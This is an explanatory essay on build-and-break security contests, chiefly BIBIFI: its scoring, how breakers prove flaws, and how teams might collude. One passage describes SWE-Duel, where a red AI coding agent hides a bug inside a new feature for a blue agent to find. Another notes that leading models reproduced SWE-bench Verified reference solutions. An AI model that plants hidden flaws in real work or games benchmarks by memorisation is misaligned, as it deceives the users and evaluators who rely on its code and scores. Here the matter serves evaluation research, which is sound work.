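# Build-and-break contests and the measurement of hidden flaws

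## Why ordinary contests miss hidden flaws, and what a second set of teams adds

In a build-and-break contest, some teams (the builders) build a system, usually a piece of software, and other teams (the breakers) earn points by proving that it has flaws. The best-documented example is Build It, Break It, Fix It (BIBIFI), a security contest that researchers at the University of Maryland first ran in 2014. Machine-learning researchers have since run related contests for image classifiers and for AI agents that write code. The Maryland group wanted a way to compare how secure different programs are, which is hard to do with an ordinary test because the flaws that matter most are often ones that nobody thought to test for.

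### What a fixed test leaves out

In one BIBIFI task, an art gallery's alarm system keeps a log of who enters and leaves each room. Builders write one program that adds events to the log and another that answers queries about it, and nobody without the right token should be able to read or alter the file. If the organisers scored these programs only on a list of queries published beforehand, with a bonus for speed and for a small file, a builder could save the log as plain text and still answer every query correctly, even though anyone who stole the file could read it. A builder who encrypted the file would gain no points for doing so and would probably lose a few, since encryption takes time and adds bytes. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) reports that some real teams did write their logs as plain text.

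Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) gave a general economic account of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, which considers workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their opening example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop fostering curiosity, creative thinking and writing and drill the tested skills instead. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces of worse quality or neglect the machines.

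In the formal version, a building contractor divides working time between t₁, work that the homeowner cannot measure (courtesy, attention to detail), and t₂, work that she can measure, such as finishing on schedule. Apart from pay, the contractor cares only about the total t₁ + t₂, not how it is split, and is willing to work up to some total T without a bonus. The job is worth B(t₁, t₂) to the homeowner, and B is zero if t₁ is zero. She pays a fixed sum plus a bonus at rate α for measured performance.

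If α is zero, the contractor works T hours and doesn't care how they are divided, so he will divide them as the homeowner asks. The job then has some positive value. If α is positive, however small, only hours on the measured task earn extra money, though hours on either task take the same effort. The contractor therefore spends every hour on the measured task, and both t₁ and the value of the job fall to zero. A negative α is no better, because the contractor then abandons the measured task and works fewer hours overall. It is therefore best to offer no bonus, even to a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

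A builder in a contest with a fixed public test is in much the same position. Passing the test is t₂, and removing flaws that the test doesn't exercise is t₁. In the model the collapse is total because the two tasks are perfect substitutes, an assumption that is too strong for real programmers. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks that make each other easier, in which case rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive. Writing clean code to pass the tests probably also makes the program somewhat more robust.

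Still, in the BIBIFI data, at least one choice, the programming language, was linked to both better speed and worse security. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Parker, Hicks and colleagues, 2019) analysed three contests from 2015 and 2016 with 156 teams in total. The most efficient submissions used C or C++, in which programmers manage memory by hand. C and C++ submissions were also 11 times more likely to have a security flaw reported against them than submissions in statically typed, memory-safe languages. If the contests had ended after the speed tests, they would have rewarded the use of C and C++ and missed these flaws. The teams picked their own languages, so the correlation may partly reflect who picks C. But the 2016 analysis by Ruef and colleagues found that the language effect vanished once they excluded memory errors, which at least makes those errors a plausible explanation.

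Holmstrom and Milgrom's main remedy, a fixed wage, doesn't work for a contest, which has to reward performance. They also suggest giving one person the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another person the rest. The Maryland group instead left the builder with both tasks and paid a second set of teams to make the unmeasured one measurable.

Suppose a builder loses P points if a flaw is proved, and puts the chance of this at q. Removing the flaw is then worth qP points on average. With a fixed public test, q is zero for every flaw outside the test. Breakers raise q above zero, and because the builder can't know beforehand where they will look, the builder can't safely limit the work to a published list of cases.

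### The three phases of BIBIFI

In the build phase, the organisers publish a specification that includes security goals, and each builder has about two weeks to write software that meets it, in any language and with any tools. Whenever a builder uploads code, the contest's servers compile it, test its correctness and speed, and update a public scoreboard. The test results determine the builder's ship score. A submission advances to the next phase if it compiles and passes the correctness tests, and if its builder hasn't deliberately made the source code unreadable.

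In the break phase, the breakers download the source code of every qualifying submission and look for flaws. A flaw is any defect that produces wrong output, causes a crash or violates a security goal. To report one, a breaker submits a break, which is a demonstration that the referee can check, usually a test case with a short explanation. For a simple wrong answer, the servers run the test case on the submission and on an oracle, the organisers' own reference program, and accept the break only if the oracle passes and the submission fails. Breakers earn more for security flaws than for ordinary errors. The organisers cap the number of breaks each team can submit against any one program. They also show each team the programs in a different random order, so that the first program on the list doesn't get all the attention.

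In the fix phase, each builder receives the breaks against its own program and may repair the code. If one repair fixes several breaks, those breaks count as one flaw, and the builder gets back the points it lost to the duplicates. The organisers check by hand that each repair is an atomic fix, one that corrects only one conceptual flaw. Without that check, a builder could rewrite half the program and claim that every break had the same cause. The organisers give separate prizes to the best builders and the best breakers, and a team can compete for both.

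### Where the format came from

Programmers were attacking each other's code for points long before 2014. On Topcoder, a platform for programming competitions, contestants are grouped into virtual rooms of twenty. After the coding phase, each can read the others' solutions and "challenge" them with a test case. A successful challenge removes the author's points for that problem and earns the challenger 50, while a failed one loses the challenger 25. In its tournaments, Topcoder allows 15 minutes for challenges online and 10 on site, then runs its own tests on the remaining solutions. The practice goes back at least to August 2002. The results table in competitiveprogramming.info's *2002-08-08 / Match Overview on topcoder* has a column for challenge points, where the top two finishers both have negative numbers.

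Codeforces, a rival site, has a version that is closer to the problem of the fixed test. A solution first has to pass a few preliminary tests, usually two to ten, which typically leave out the largest inputs and the awkward special cases. A contestant who has passed them may lock the problem, which means they can no longer resubmit but can try to break the solutions of others in the same room. These are small puzzles, though, and the contest only tests whether the answer is right, not whether an attacker could steal anything from the program.

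Security people had their own kind of contest, capture-the-flag (CTF). In the version at DEF CON, a hacker convention, all teams run identical copies of a faulty system, and each tries to exploit the faults in the others' copies while patching its own. A team that breaks in gets a secret key, the flag. In collegiate cyber-defence competitions the teams only defend. Both formats train people to find and patch flaws in a system that someone else wrote, and Parker and colleagues object that neither tests whether a contestant can write a secure one. BIBIFI takes the writing from the programming contest and the attacking from capture-the-flag. It also gives the organisers many more targets for their effort, since every qualifying program is a new one. In their slides for the talk *Build It Break It Fix It*, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues describe this as having "amplified one CTF problem into N".

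Ruef, Hicks and colleagues originally designed the contest as an experiment. *Build It Break It*, the paper that introduced it, notes that there was little evidence about which tools, methods and languages lead to secure software. Companies could buy analysis tools or pay for code reviews, but couldn't find out how much security they got for the money. In the contest, every team of builders gets the same problem and chooses its own methods. The researchers record those choices and try to explain the final scores by them. This works only if the scores track security. Otherwise, a correlation between scores and, say, code review would be very weak evidence that code review makes software more secure.

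The pilot, in early 2014, was open only to people at the organisers' own institutions. The task was to write a secure parser, a program that reads structured data, because attackers often target parsers. But a parser written in a memory-safe language is already fairly safe. The builders chose such languages, and the breakers had nothing left to find. For the next run, in autumn 2014, the organisers switched to the gallery log, which requires some cryptography as well as a safe language. Only one team qualified in the planned three-day build phase, so the organisers extended it to nearly two weeks. Of 90 registered teams, 28 did some development and 11 produced a qualifying program. The breakers proved 178 distinct flaws in those 11 programs. Ruef and colleagues say the numbers were too small to support conclusions about methods. The two runs do suggest that breakers add information only when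 the task leaves them something to attack.

The format has spread modestly since then. Several universities have used the BIBIFI software in their courses, and others have built variants. Parker and colleagues describe one, Git-based CTF, in which builders lose points at intervals until they repair a reported flaw. They thought this might help in their own contest, where many builders skipped the fix phase.

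### Three formats

In contests such as BIBIFI, teams attack finished submissions. These breakers can read the code, choose their targets, and spend a week on one program and ten minutes on the next. This lets them design an attack for one particular program, but some programs get more scrutiny than others.

In another format the organisers run every attack against every defence. Google Brain, a research group at Google, organised such a competition for NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference. It concerned adversarial examples, which are inputs, here images, altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Some teams submitted programs that alter images, and others submitted classifiers meant to resist the alterations. The organisers ran all the attacks on 5,000 images that they had kept secret, then ran every classifier on the altered images. This produced an attack-by-defence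 table, with an entry for each pairing. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), which describes the winning defence, 107 teams submitted defences. They faced 91 attacks that aimed at any wrong label and 65 that aimed at a particular one.

The organisers' case for the grid resembles the argument about fixed tests. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out that a researcher who proposes a defence usually also picks the attacks that test it. If the defence holds, it may be strong, or it may not have met the right attack. Independent teams who want to win are a harsher test than a list the defender drew up, though Kurakin and colleagues rank such a test below a mathematical proof.

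In the last format, a red team (the attackers) plants a flaw and a blue team (the defenders) looks for it. A recent example is *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which both teams are AI coding agents. The red agent adds a feature to a real software project and hides a bug inside it. The blue agent reviews the change without being told that there is a bug, and wins only if its revised code passes tests it has never seen. It can't just delete the new code, because the feature has to keep working. Minn and colleagues chose this design partly because public tests become less reliable over time. They note that OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, after it found that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions. In SWE-Duel the agents write the tasks themselves, so there are no existing solutions for them to have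 memorized.

When flaws are planted, the referee also knows how many there are. Minn and colleagues can report that their best solver, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool, repaired 98.3% of the bugs it reviewed. Nobody can express BIBIFI's 178 flaws as a percentage of the total, because nobody knows how many flaws the 11 programs contained. But somebody had to think of each planted flaw, and the flaws that builders leave by accident may be quite different.

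### Two open questions

It is unclear whether contest points measure robustness. In BIBIFI, a builder loses points for each distinct flaw that breakers prove, so the best possible resilience score is zero. A program can score zero because it has no flaws or because nobody examined it for long. In 2016, Ruef and colleagues acknowledged that breakers may lack the time or skill to find every flaw, and that some programs may get less scrutiny than others. They expected a large enough pool of breakers to give good coverage anyway. That is a reasonable hope, but it needs checking against programs whose flaws are already known.

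Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument also explains what breakers ignore. Breakers earn points for breaks that the referee accepts, so accepted breaks are their measured task, and they earn nothing for finding a flaw that the referee can't confirm. In the 2015 contest, for example, builders wrote a cash machine and a bank that talk over a network, and breakers could intercept and tamper with the messages. If the programs then froze or lost a message, the referee couldn't tell whether the builder's code or the breaker's interference was at fault. The organisers therefore disallowed such reports, which left breakers no reason to write up flaws of that kind.

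## How a breaker proves that a flaw exists

In BIBIFI, the contest's servers check almost all breaks, and people step in only for a few kinds of dispute. Breakers in the 2015 gallery-log contest submitted 24,796 breaks. At five minutes each, a human judge would have needed more than 2,000 hours to check them. A breaker therefore has to supply evidence that a program can check. This is easy when the flaw is a wrong answer but harder when it lets someone steal a secret or forge a record, and the organisers had to design a different check for each of their three problems.

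### What breakers can attack

A submission must build and run on a standard Linux virtual machine (a simulated computer) and pass all the required tests before anyone can attack it. The organisers share the virtual machine with the teams in advance, and it has no network access. In the gallery-log problem, which Parker and colleagues call Secure Log, the program must be able to report who is in the gallery now and where a given person has been. Builders can add two harder queries for extra points. 61 programs qualified in Secure Log, 40 in the cash-machine contest (ATM) and 29 in a 2016 contest about a shared database (Multiuser DB).

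Because every target has already passed the required tests, a break can only succeed on a case that those tests didn't cover. The organisers therefore have to consider how many tests to write. If they write too few, ordinary errors will distract the breakers from security, but if they write too many, there will be too few errors left to separate good breakers from poor ones.

Breakers receive the complete source code of every qualifying program, so they know how it stores its data, which encryption library it uses and how it builds its keys. Builders therefore can't rely on keeping their methods secret. Only the secrets that the problem defines stay hidden, such as the token that protects a log. The rule against deliberately unreadable code is meant to stop builders from hiding their methods. In Secure Log, no breaker accused a builder of violating it.

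### Proving a wrong answer

A break is a small file that names the target and lists a sequence of commands with the output each should produce. The breaker adds it to the team's code repository, and the servers fetch it, start a fresh virtual machine and run the commands.

*Break It*, a set of rules for a University of Maryland course that reused the log problem, gives a simple sample break. Its commands record that a guest, Gerda, enters the gallery at time 0 and room 16 at time 1, then query which rooms she has visited. The servers run the commands on the oracle and then on the target, and the break is valid if the printed output or the return codes differ.

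In the main contests, the servers also check the breaker's expected output. They accept a break only when the oracle produces that output and the target doesn't. If both produce it, the test has not shown a flaw. If neither does, the breaker has probably misread the specification.

Sometimes the target behaves as the breaker expects but the oracle does not. The breaker and the builder may have made the same mistake, or the oracle may be wrong. Breakers can earn points by reporting places where the oracle contradicts the written specification. The organisers judge these reports by hand and received few of them in Secure Log.

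The specification may also be vague, so that the oracle's behaviour is only one of several reasonable ones. The University of Maryland course rejects correctness breaks that depend on an ambiguity, or on a difference between the specification and the oracle, and lets builders dispute such breaks in the fix phase. According to the course's *Part 1 (Build it)*, teams could also run their own commands on the oracle through the contest website. This probably prevented some arguments, but it also let careful builders copy the oracle wherever the specification was unclear.

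A program can crash for harmless reasons, and BIBIFI gives crashes their own category only when a memory error is the cause. The course asks the breaker to explain, in up to 250 words, why they think a memory error caused the crash. Secure Log had five crashes from memory errors, all in C or C++ programs. Parker and colleagues examined two of them by hand and found that an attacker could exploit both.

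The organisers have to run code written by contestants, who have something to gain from cheating. They run each test on a fresh machine so that one team's code can't affect later tests. To prevent anyone from winning by hacking the contest itself, they wrote its website in Haskell, a language whose type system protects against common memory errors, and added a layer that stops users from seeing each other's data.

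### Proving that someone can read or forge a log

Comparing outputs doesn't help much in testing the log's security, because a plain-text log gives the same answers as an encrypted one. Every builder also invents a different file format, so the oracle can't inspect the file either, and the organisers needed another kind of evidence.

A breaker proved a privacy flaw by revealing something that only a successful attacker could know. Before the break phase, the servers used each submission to create some log files from randomly generated events, with a secret token for each file. Breakers received the files but not the tokens. For some files, they didn't receive the list of events either. The breaker submitted a query about one of those files, together with the answer. The servers ran the query with the real token, and if the answer matched, the break was valid.

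In the example from Parker and colleagues, the correct answer is that Fred is in room 816706605. Nobody would guess that number, so a breaker who submits it must have got it from the file. The proof is stronger when the answer is harder to guess. A yes-or-no question would be a poor test, because a breaker with no attack would be right half the time by guessing.

A breaker can prove a flaw without explaining the attack, because the servers check only the result. One team noticed that a submission shortened the token before using it as a key, which left so few possible keys that the team could find the right one in at most fifty attempts. The team only had to submit the contents of the log, and the same check would have worked for a different attack.

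To prove an integrity flaw, the breaker has to change a log without the token and have the program accept the result. Here the breakers did get the list of events for about half of the log files, so they could try to forge those logs without first working out what was in them. The breaker submits an altered copy of the file and a query, and the servers run the query on the original and the altered copy with the correct token. A sound program detects the tampering and reports an error. The break is valid if the program instead gives a normal answer that differs from the correct one.

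A common mistake made such forgeries easy. Many builders protected each record in the log separately, which is faster than protecting the whole file every time someone adds an event. Their programs also assumed that events had happened in the order their records appeared in the file. A breaker could swap two encrypted records without being able to read either. Each record was still genuine, so the program accepted the file and reported a different history of who had been where.

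### A replayed deposit

In the ATM problem, the attacker sits on the network between the cash machine and the bank, and can read, change, drop or insert messages. The attacker doesn't have the file that the bank and the cash machine use to recognise each other, or the customers' card files, which work like PINs.

The breaker submits a program, because a list of commands can't describe an attack of this kind. The program is a proxy that all messages between the cash machine and the bank pass through. The organisers supplied a basic Python version that only forwards messages, for breakers to modify. The proxy can also use a "command server", run by the contest, to carry out transactions at the cash machine.

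Parker and colleagues describe an attack, based on a real one, against a program that encrypted its messages but didn't include a nonce, a value that is used only once and makes every message different. The attack works as follows, with sums that I have chosen only for illustration:

1. The proxy asks the command server to open an account with $1,000 and then to deposit $100.
2. The cash machine encrypts the deposit message and sends it. The proxy forwards it to the bank and keeps a copy.
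3. The proxy sends the copy. The bank program decrypts it, finds a valid deposit and credits another $100, so the balance is now $1,200.
4. The proxy declares the test complete. The servers then run the same cash-machine commands on the oracle's cash machine and bank, with no proxy in between. The oracle's balance is $1,100.

The balances differ, so the servers accept the break. The proxy never decrypted anything and only needed to know that the message was a deposit. If the target's bank had rejected the copy, the balances would have matched and the break would have failed.

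The proxy may request the card file of any account it told the command server to open. Someone with the card can change the balance legitimately, so a difference in that balance would not prove a flaw. The servers therefore compare balances only for accounts whose cards the proxy never received. They also compare what the cash machine printed.

Another breaker exploited a program whose builder had written the encryption from scratch and added no randomness. The encrypted messages hardly changed from one transaction to the next, and the breaker changed the amount of a withdrawal by flipping bits in one of them. The same comparison with the oracle is enough to catch the altered withdrawal.

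Breakers prove privacy flaws much as they do for the log, except that the contest creates the secret during the test. The command server picks a random amount and a random account name. The proxy isn't given them but can use them in commands, for instance by asking for a new account whose opening balance is the secret amount. If the program sends its messages unencrypted, the proxy can read the amount as it goes past. It then submits the amount to the command server as proof of the leak.

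One breaker found a balance even though the program encrypted its messages and checked that they were genuine. The program used no randomness, so a message refusing a withdrawal always looked different from one approving it. The breaker tried withdrawing different amounts, observed which attempts succeeded, and used binary search to halve the possible range each time. For a balance between zero and $1,000, about 17 attempts are enough to find it to the cent.

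### Who may read what in a shared database

The Multiuser DB problem asks for a server that stores data for several users and controls who may read or change each item. Users can pass their rights on to other users. The organisers assumed that the network was safe, so the only attackers are users who send requests to the server.

Here the oracle can judge security directly, because the specification determines whether each request should succeed. In one example from Parker and colleagues, an administrator stores a value called "secret" and gives a user named Bob no right to it. When Bob asks to read it, the oracle denies the request. If the target returns the value, the breaker has proved a privacy flaw. The test for integrity is the same except that Bob tries to change the value.

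The third kind of security flaw in this problem is a violation of availability. A breaker proves one by showing that the target reports an error on a legal request that the oracle carries out, or that the target fails to respond within a fixed time.

All but one of the teams wrote their own access checks, and many of the errors were in the rules for passing on rights. Suppose Alice lets Bob read an item, Bob lets Charlie read it, and Alice then withdraws Bob's right. Charlie's right depended on Bob's, so it should lapse too. Many programs didn't follow the chain back to its start, so Charlie could still read the item. Another program skipped its access checks for any user to whom nobody had passed rights.

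Breakers could demonstrate flaws like these with a few ordinary requests, and they could try the same requests on other targets because every server accepted the same command language. In the 2019 preprint, Parker and colleagues say they saw no sophisticated attacks on this problem, only tests of unusual cases.

### How many breaks the servers accepted

The servers rejected 15,314 of the 24,796 breaks submitted in Secure Log. The numbers of breaks submitted and accepted come from Parker and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

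| Contest | Breaks submitted | Accepted | Rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Log (2015) | 24,796 | 9,482 | 15,314 | 38% |
| ATM (2015) | 3,701 | 2,482 | 1,219 | 67% |
| Multiuser DB (2016) | 3,749 | 2,046 | 1,703 | 55% |

Parker and colleagues don't explain why the share was so much lower in Secure Log. One possible reason is that its commands had many options, which gave breakers more chances to find subtle errors but also to misread the specification. Breakers also had little reason to be careful, because the scoring rules that Parker and colleagues describe don't deduct points for a failed break, whereas Topcoder deducts points for a failed challenge.

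I wouldn't count all 15,314 rejections as false accusations, because a break can fail when the breaker makes a mistake in the file, and the same team may then have submitted a corrected version. But the figure suggests that the oracle is necessary. If the organisers had accepted every break without checking it, builders in Secure Log would have lost points for more than 15,000 unconfirmed claims.

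Secure Log had about 155 accepted breaks for each qualifying program, but many of them showed the same flaw, so the contest needs a way to merge duplicates to count flaws.

### What the referee can't establish

The privacy and integrity checks for Secure Log and ATM show that an attack worked, but not which mistake made it possible. A breaker proves a privacy flaw in a log by submitting only the correct answer to a query, which doesn't show whether the cause was a short key, a homemade cipher or no encryption at all. Two breakers who submit correct answers may have used the same flaw or different ones. Repairing one flaw doesn't reveal which of the breaks depended on it.

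The organisers dealt with this by counting at most one privacy break and one integrity break against each program in these two contests. The rule keeps builders from losing points repeatedly for one mistake, but it also means that a program with six integrity flaws loses the same number of points for integrity as a program with one. Once a breaker has proved one integrity flaw in a program, they gain nothing by looking for another there.

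Multiuser DB didn't need this limit. A break there consists of particular requests that the target handles wrongly, so once the builder fixes a flaw, every break that depended on it stops working. Breakers could submit up to five breaks against each program, and all five could be security flaws.

In the ATM contest, the organisers also threw out any run that hung or stopped with a protocol error, since the breaker's proxy could have caused the failure. Builders could design their own message formats, so the servers could not inspect the messages to work out who was at fault.

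This is a serious omission for a bank. Suppose that one malformed message puts the bank program into an endless loop, so that no customer can withdraw money until somebody restarts it. Anyone on the network could shut down every cash machine, and a breaker who discovered this couldn't report it. The organisers might have caught some of these cases by removing the proxy after the attack, so that it could no longer block messages, and checking whether the bank still served an honest customer. But this would have needed a separate kind of test, and the organisers chose to reject some real flaws rather than punish builders for something the breaker had done.

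In Multiuser DB the referee made the opposite mistake and accepted ordinary errors as security flaws, because of how the rules defined availability. Suppose a minor error prevents a target from storing a certain kind of list. The breaker sends a request to store such a list and then a request to read it. The oracle returns the list, while the target reports an error because the list isn't there. Under the rules, reporting an error on a legal request violates availability, so the servers would record a security flaw, even though the breaker has found a real storage error and nobody's access is under attack.

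Parker and colleagues explain that breakers could present a correctness error as a security flaw by making the target's stored data differ from the oracle's. They had an incentive to do so because a security flaw was worth four times as much. The organisers noticed only after the contest had ended. They reclassified these breaks as correctness errors for their statistical analysis, but acknowledge that breakers might have spent more time looking for real security flaws if the breaks had been classified correctly during the contest.

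An oracle shows only whether two programs behave differently. People have to decide beforehand which differences count as security flaws, and breakers will look for gaps in that definition as well as in the code.

Some of these difficulties would go away if people judged the breaks. In a Maryland course, Votipka (2020), in *In-class break time*, told students that they could submit "textual" breaks, which contain no program to run. Other slides from the University of Maryland show that the course's ordinary breaks already came with a written description of why the behaviour was a flaw. A written argument could cover a bank that hangs, or a weak key that would take a lot of computation to exploit. Judging by hand is practical in a class, where the teacher knows the students and has to mark their work anyway. It would be much harder in an open contest with thousands of breaks, and the judges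 would have to decide whether an argument is right without seeing the attack work.

More recent exercises still require breakers to demonstrate a flaw. George Washington University's *Faculty Development Summer Institute 2026* (2026) includes a build, break and fix activity in which participants direct AI agents to write a web application. Every application has to satisfy the same five properties, which lets the organisers compare breaks across teams. A break is valid only if it shows a violation of one of those properties through the running application's interface. Participants can't edit the application's code or read its secret files to produce the violation.

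In BIBIFI, a breaker who spots a mistake in the source code and describes it correctly earns no points, and the builder loses none, unless the breaker also produces a break that the referee accepts.

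## How builders and breakers earn and lose points

When the servers accept a break, the breaker gains points and the builder loses the same number, which depends on the kind of flaw. The possible loss affects how people write their programs, because a builder who takes a shortcut to make a program faster gains points for speed but risks losing more if a breaker finds a flaw in the shortcut.

### Points for building

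A builder's final score is the ship score plus the resilience score. Parker and colleagues express every amount as a multiple of a constant, M, which they set to 50 in the three main contests. Each required correctness test is worth M, or 50 points, and each test of an optional feature is worth M/2, or 25. Every score scales with M, so its value doesn't affect who wins.

A performance test measures something like running time or file size, where less is better. It is worth

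M × (worst − v) / (worst − best)

points, where v is the builder's own measurement and "best" and "worst" are the lowest and highest measurements among the submissions. The best program earns 50 points and the worst earns nothing.

Parker and colleagues give an example with three teams, whose programs all pass the required tests and so earn 250 points each. On the only performance test, the programs take 4, 5 and 9 seconds. Team 1 earns 50 points, Team 3 earns nothing, and Team 2 earns 50 × (9 − 5)/(9 − 4) = 40. Only Team 2 implements the optional feature, for which it earns another 25 points. The ship scores are therefore 300, 315 and 250.

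A builder's speed points depend on how slow the other programs are. Suppose a fourth team enters a program that takes 104 seconds. Team 2 now earns 49.5 points for speed, and Team 3 earns 47.5 instead of nothing. One very slow program has almost removed the reward for speed among the other three, although they haven't changed. Ruef and colleagues describe an earlier version of the rules that gave points by rank, with M for first place, zero for last and equal steps in between. A very slow program matters less under that rule because it only adds one place at the bottom. But a program that comes second by a hundredth of a second loses as many points as one that comes second by several seconds.

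The resilience score starts at zero, and the organisers subtract a penalty P for each distinct flaw:

| Kind of flaw | P | With M = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness error | M/2 | 25 |
| Crash that violates memory safety | M | 50 |
| Exploit or other security violation | 2M | 100 |

An exploit therefore costs four times as much as a correctness error, and as much as a builder can earn from two performance tests. In the three-team example, breakers prove an exploit against Team 1, a correctness error against Team 2 and an exploit against Team 3. The final build scores are 200, 290 and 150. (Parker and colleagues label these totals "resilience score" in their example, but by their own definition the resilience scores are −100, −25 and −100.)

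A builder considering a shortcut can compare the points it would gain with the points it could be expected to lose. In Secure Log, for example, some builders protected each record separately to save time. If that shortcut earns 30 points for speed, it is worth taking only if the chance that a breaker proves the flaw is below 30%.

The organisers counted at most one privacy break and one integrity break against each program in Secure Log, so a builder who stored the log as plain text lost at most 200 points for it. The builder was still unlikely to come out ahead, because skipping encryption would have had to gain more than 200 points, which is more than the total available from four performance tests.

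### Points for breaking

A team's break score is the sum of the P values of the flaws it has proved. During the break phase, every accepted break counts in full. After the fix phase, if several of a team's breaks turn out to show the same flaw in the same program, the organisers count only one of them. They then apply the split rule, which gives each team P/N points for a flaw that N teams found.

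In an invented example under the rules of Multiuser DB, the shared-database contest, breakers A and B both prove the same exploit against one program. A also submits two correctness breaks and B submits one, all three with the same cause. C submits one correctness break with a different cause.

| Team | Accepted breaks | Points before fixes | Points after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 exploit, 2 correctness | 150 | 62.5 |
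| B | 1 exploit, 1 correctness | 125 | 62.5 |
| C | 1 correctness | 25 | 25 |
| Builder | | −300 | −150 |

Before the fix phase, the referee has six breaks and doesn't know that any of them are related. The builder loses 100 points for each of the two exploits and 25 for each of the four correctness breaks, a total of 300.

The builder then submits two atomic fixes. The first repairs the exploit and makes both exploit breaks fail, so the builder gets 100 points back, and A and B receive 50 each. The second repairs the common cause of three correctness breaks and returns 50 points to the builder. A's two breaks now count as one, so A and B split the 25 points evenly, 12.5 each. C alone found the other correctness error and keeps all 25 points.

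The builder's final loss of 150 points equals the breakers' total gain. The same is true of any single flaw, because N teams that each gain P/N points gain P points in total. The builder loses the same number of points for a flaw no matter how many teams find it.

The builder gains no points by repairing C's flaw. Only one break showed it, so there is no duplicate to remove, and the builder loses 25 points either way. For scoring purposes, the fix phase is a way to prove that breaks are duplicates, and the builder has to do that work. If it submits no fixes, as often happened, it stays at −300, and A and B keep 150 and 125. The breakers' final scores therefore depend partly on whether the builders they attacked submitted fixes.

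Builders lost as many points as breakers gained, with one exception. In the autumn 2014 contest, the organisers invited two professional teams, from the security firm Cyberpoint and from AT&T, to attack the programs alongside the students. The flaws these teams found counted against the builders, but Ruef and colleagues report that they didn't affect the student breakers' scores. This gave the programs more scrutiny without making the students compete with professionals for points.

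### What the other rules are for

The organisers wanted breakers to examine many programs and look for different flaws in each. The cap on breaks per target helps with both, because a team that reaches it must move to another program, and a team with few breaks left has reason not to use them on near-copies of the same test. The cap was ten in Secure Log and five in Multiuser DB. For the ATM contest, Parker and colleagues give it as ten in one passage but imply in another that it was five.

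The average team stayed well below the cap. Based on the numbers of teams and accepted breaks, a breaker proved an average of about 2.4 breaks against each program in Secure Log and about 2.2 in Multiuser DB. The cap probably mattered most to teams that could produce many tests quickly.

The organisers randomised the order in which breakers saw the programs but grouped the list by details such as programming language, so a breaker looking for memory errors could go straight to the programs in C. The random order could even out attention among similar programs, but not between languages.

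Live scores have a different purpose in each phase. Builders can see that a rival's program is faster and keep improving their own. Breakers can see which programs have lost no points yet, and another team is less likely to find the same flaw in one of those. In the fix phase, builders can watch their points come back. But builders who see that they can't win may stop taking part. Parker and colleagues considered hiding the scores for this reason, but thought that breakers would then have less incentive to attack programs that nobody had broken.

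The live break score doesn't show how many other teams have found the same flaw, because the organisers apply the split rule only after the fix phase. This makes it harder for a team to decide which flaws to submit twice under two names, a trick that matters more under some of the payment rules below.

Building and breaking have separate prizes because, with a single total, a team with a mediocre program could win by finding many flaws in other teams' programs. The organisers then couldn't say that the winner had written the best software. Separate prizes also let teams enter only one part. In Multiuser DB, 11 of the 33 breaking teams hadn't qualified as builders.

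The prizes changed in 2016. UMIACS's *Paper on Build It, Break It, Fix It Competition Sheds Light*, a news item from a computing institute at the University of Maryland, reports a prize pool of up to $13,500 and says only the top two teams received cash in earlier contests. In 2016 the organisers paid the top three teams, sorted lower-placed teams into brackets and drew one winner at random from each bracket. The winner from fourth and fifth place received $500, and the winner from sixth and seventh received $375. Teams taking the contest as part of an online course weren't eligible for the bracket prizes. The organisers hoped builders would submit more fixes to reach a higher bracket, but this didn't happen.

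### Three ways to collude

BIBIFI teams can work from anywhere, and no judge watches whom they talk to. Parker and colleagues consider three kinds of collusion and say that the scoring discourages each one, but the arithmetic only partly supports this claim.

Two breakers can trade flaws without losing points. Parker and colleagues argue that if two breakers submit the same flaw, each gets fewer points for it. A breaker who gives a flaw away and gets nothing in return does lose points this way. But suppose A and B have each found a different exploit that nobody else has found, and each has 100 points. If they swap, each gets half the points for two exploits, which is still 100. The trade leaves their scores unchanged, though each uses up one more of the submissions the cap allows.

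The trade raises A's and B's scores if another team has found the same flaws. Suppose C has found both exploits. Without a trade, A and B have 50 points each and C has 100. If A and B swap, three teams share each exploit, so all three have about 66.7 points. A and B each gain a third, and C loses its lead. The builder's score doesn't change, so the trade can distort only the breakers' ranking.

One person who enters under two names can submit the same flaw from both. If one other team has also found the flaw, the cheat holds two of the three shares and gets 66.7 points instead of 50. If nobody else has found it, the two entries get 100 points in total, the same as one entry would. Under the plain split rule, a second entry therefore never lowers the cheat's combined score. It may not help win a prize, because the points are spread over two teams, but a person who shares flaws among several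 teams raises the chance that one of them does well at an honest team's expense.

A builder and a breaker may have a reason to cooperate because they compete in separate rankings, and points that are useless to one team may be valuable to its partner. Parker and colleagues say that neither has a reason to help the other, because a flaw takes from the builder exactly what it gives to the breaker. That would rule out a reason to cooperate if the two were competing for one prize.

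Suppose team X is a weak builder and team Y is a good breaker. Under Multiuser DB rules, X plants five separate bugs in the part of its program that checks users' rights. Each looks like an ordinary mistake, and the program still passes the required tests. X tells Y where the bugs are, and Y submits five exploits. If nobody else finds them, Y gains 500 points and X loses 500, which doesn't matter to X because it had no hope of a building prize. The teams can then share any breaking prize Y wins.

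Y can also put five mistakes into its own program for the other team to find, so that both teams trade 500 build points for 500 break points. That is a useful amount, since Parker and colleagues found that each additional team member was associated with about 387 more break points on average before the fix phase, and most of those points were liable to be split later.

The cap limits each accomplice's gift to 500 points, though Y could recruit several accomplices. Other breakers can also read X's source code, and if one of them finds a deliberate mistake, Y's share drops to 50 points. The organisers might become suspicious if one team found five flaws that everyone else had missed in the same program. A very good breaker might do that honestly, but would probably do it with many programs, not only a friend's.

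A breaker who finds an exploit in a leading builder's program could also agree not to report it in exchange for a share of the building prize. This is much less reliable than the deliberate mistakes, because the builder loses 100 points as soon as any other breaker reports the flaw. Adding breakers makes this deal less valuable, but it does little against a well-hidden deliberate mistake that only one breaker knows about.

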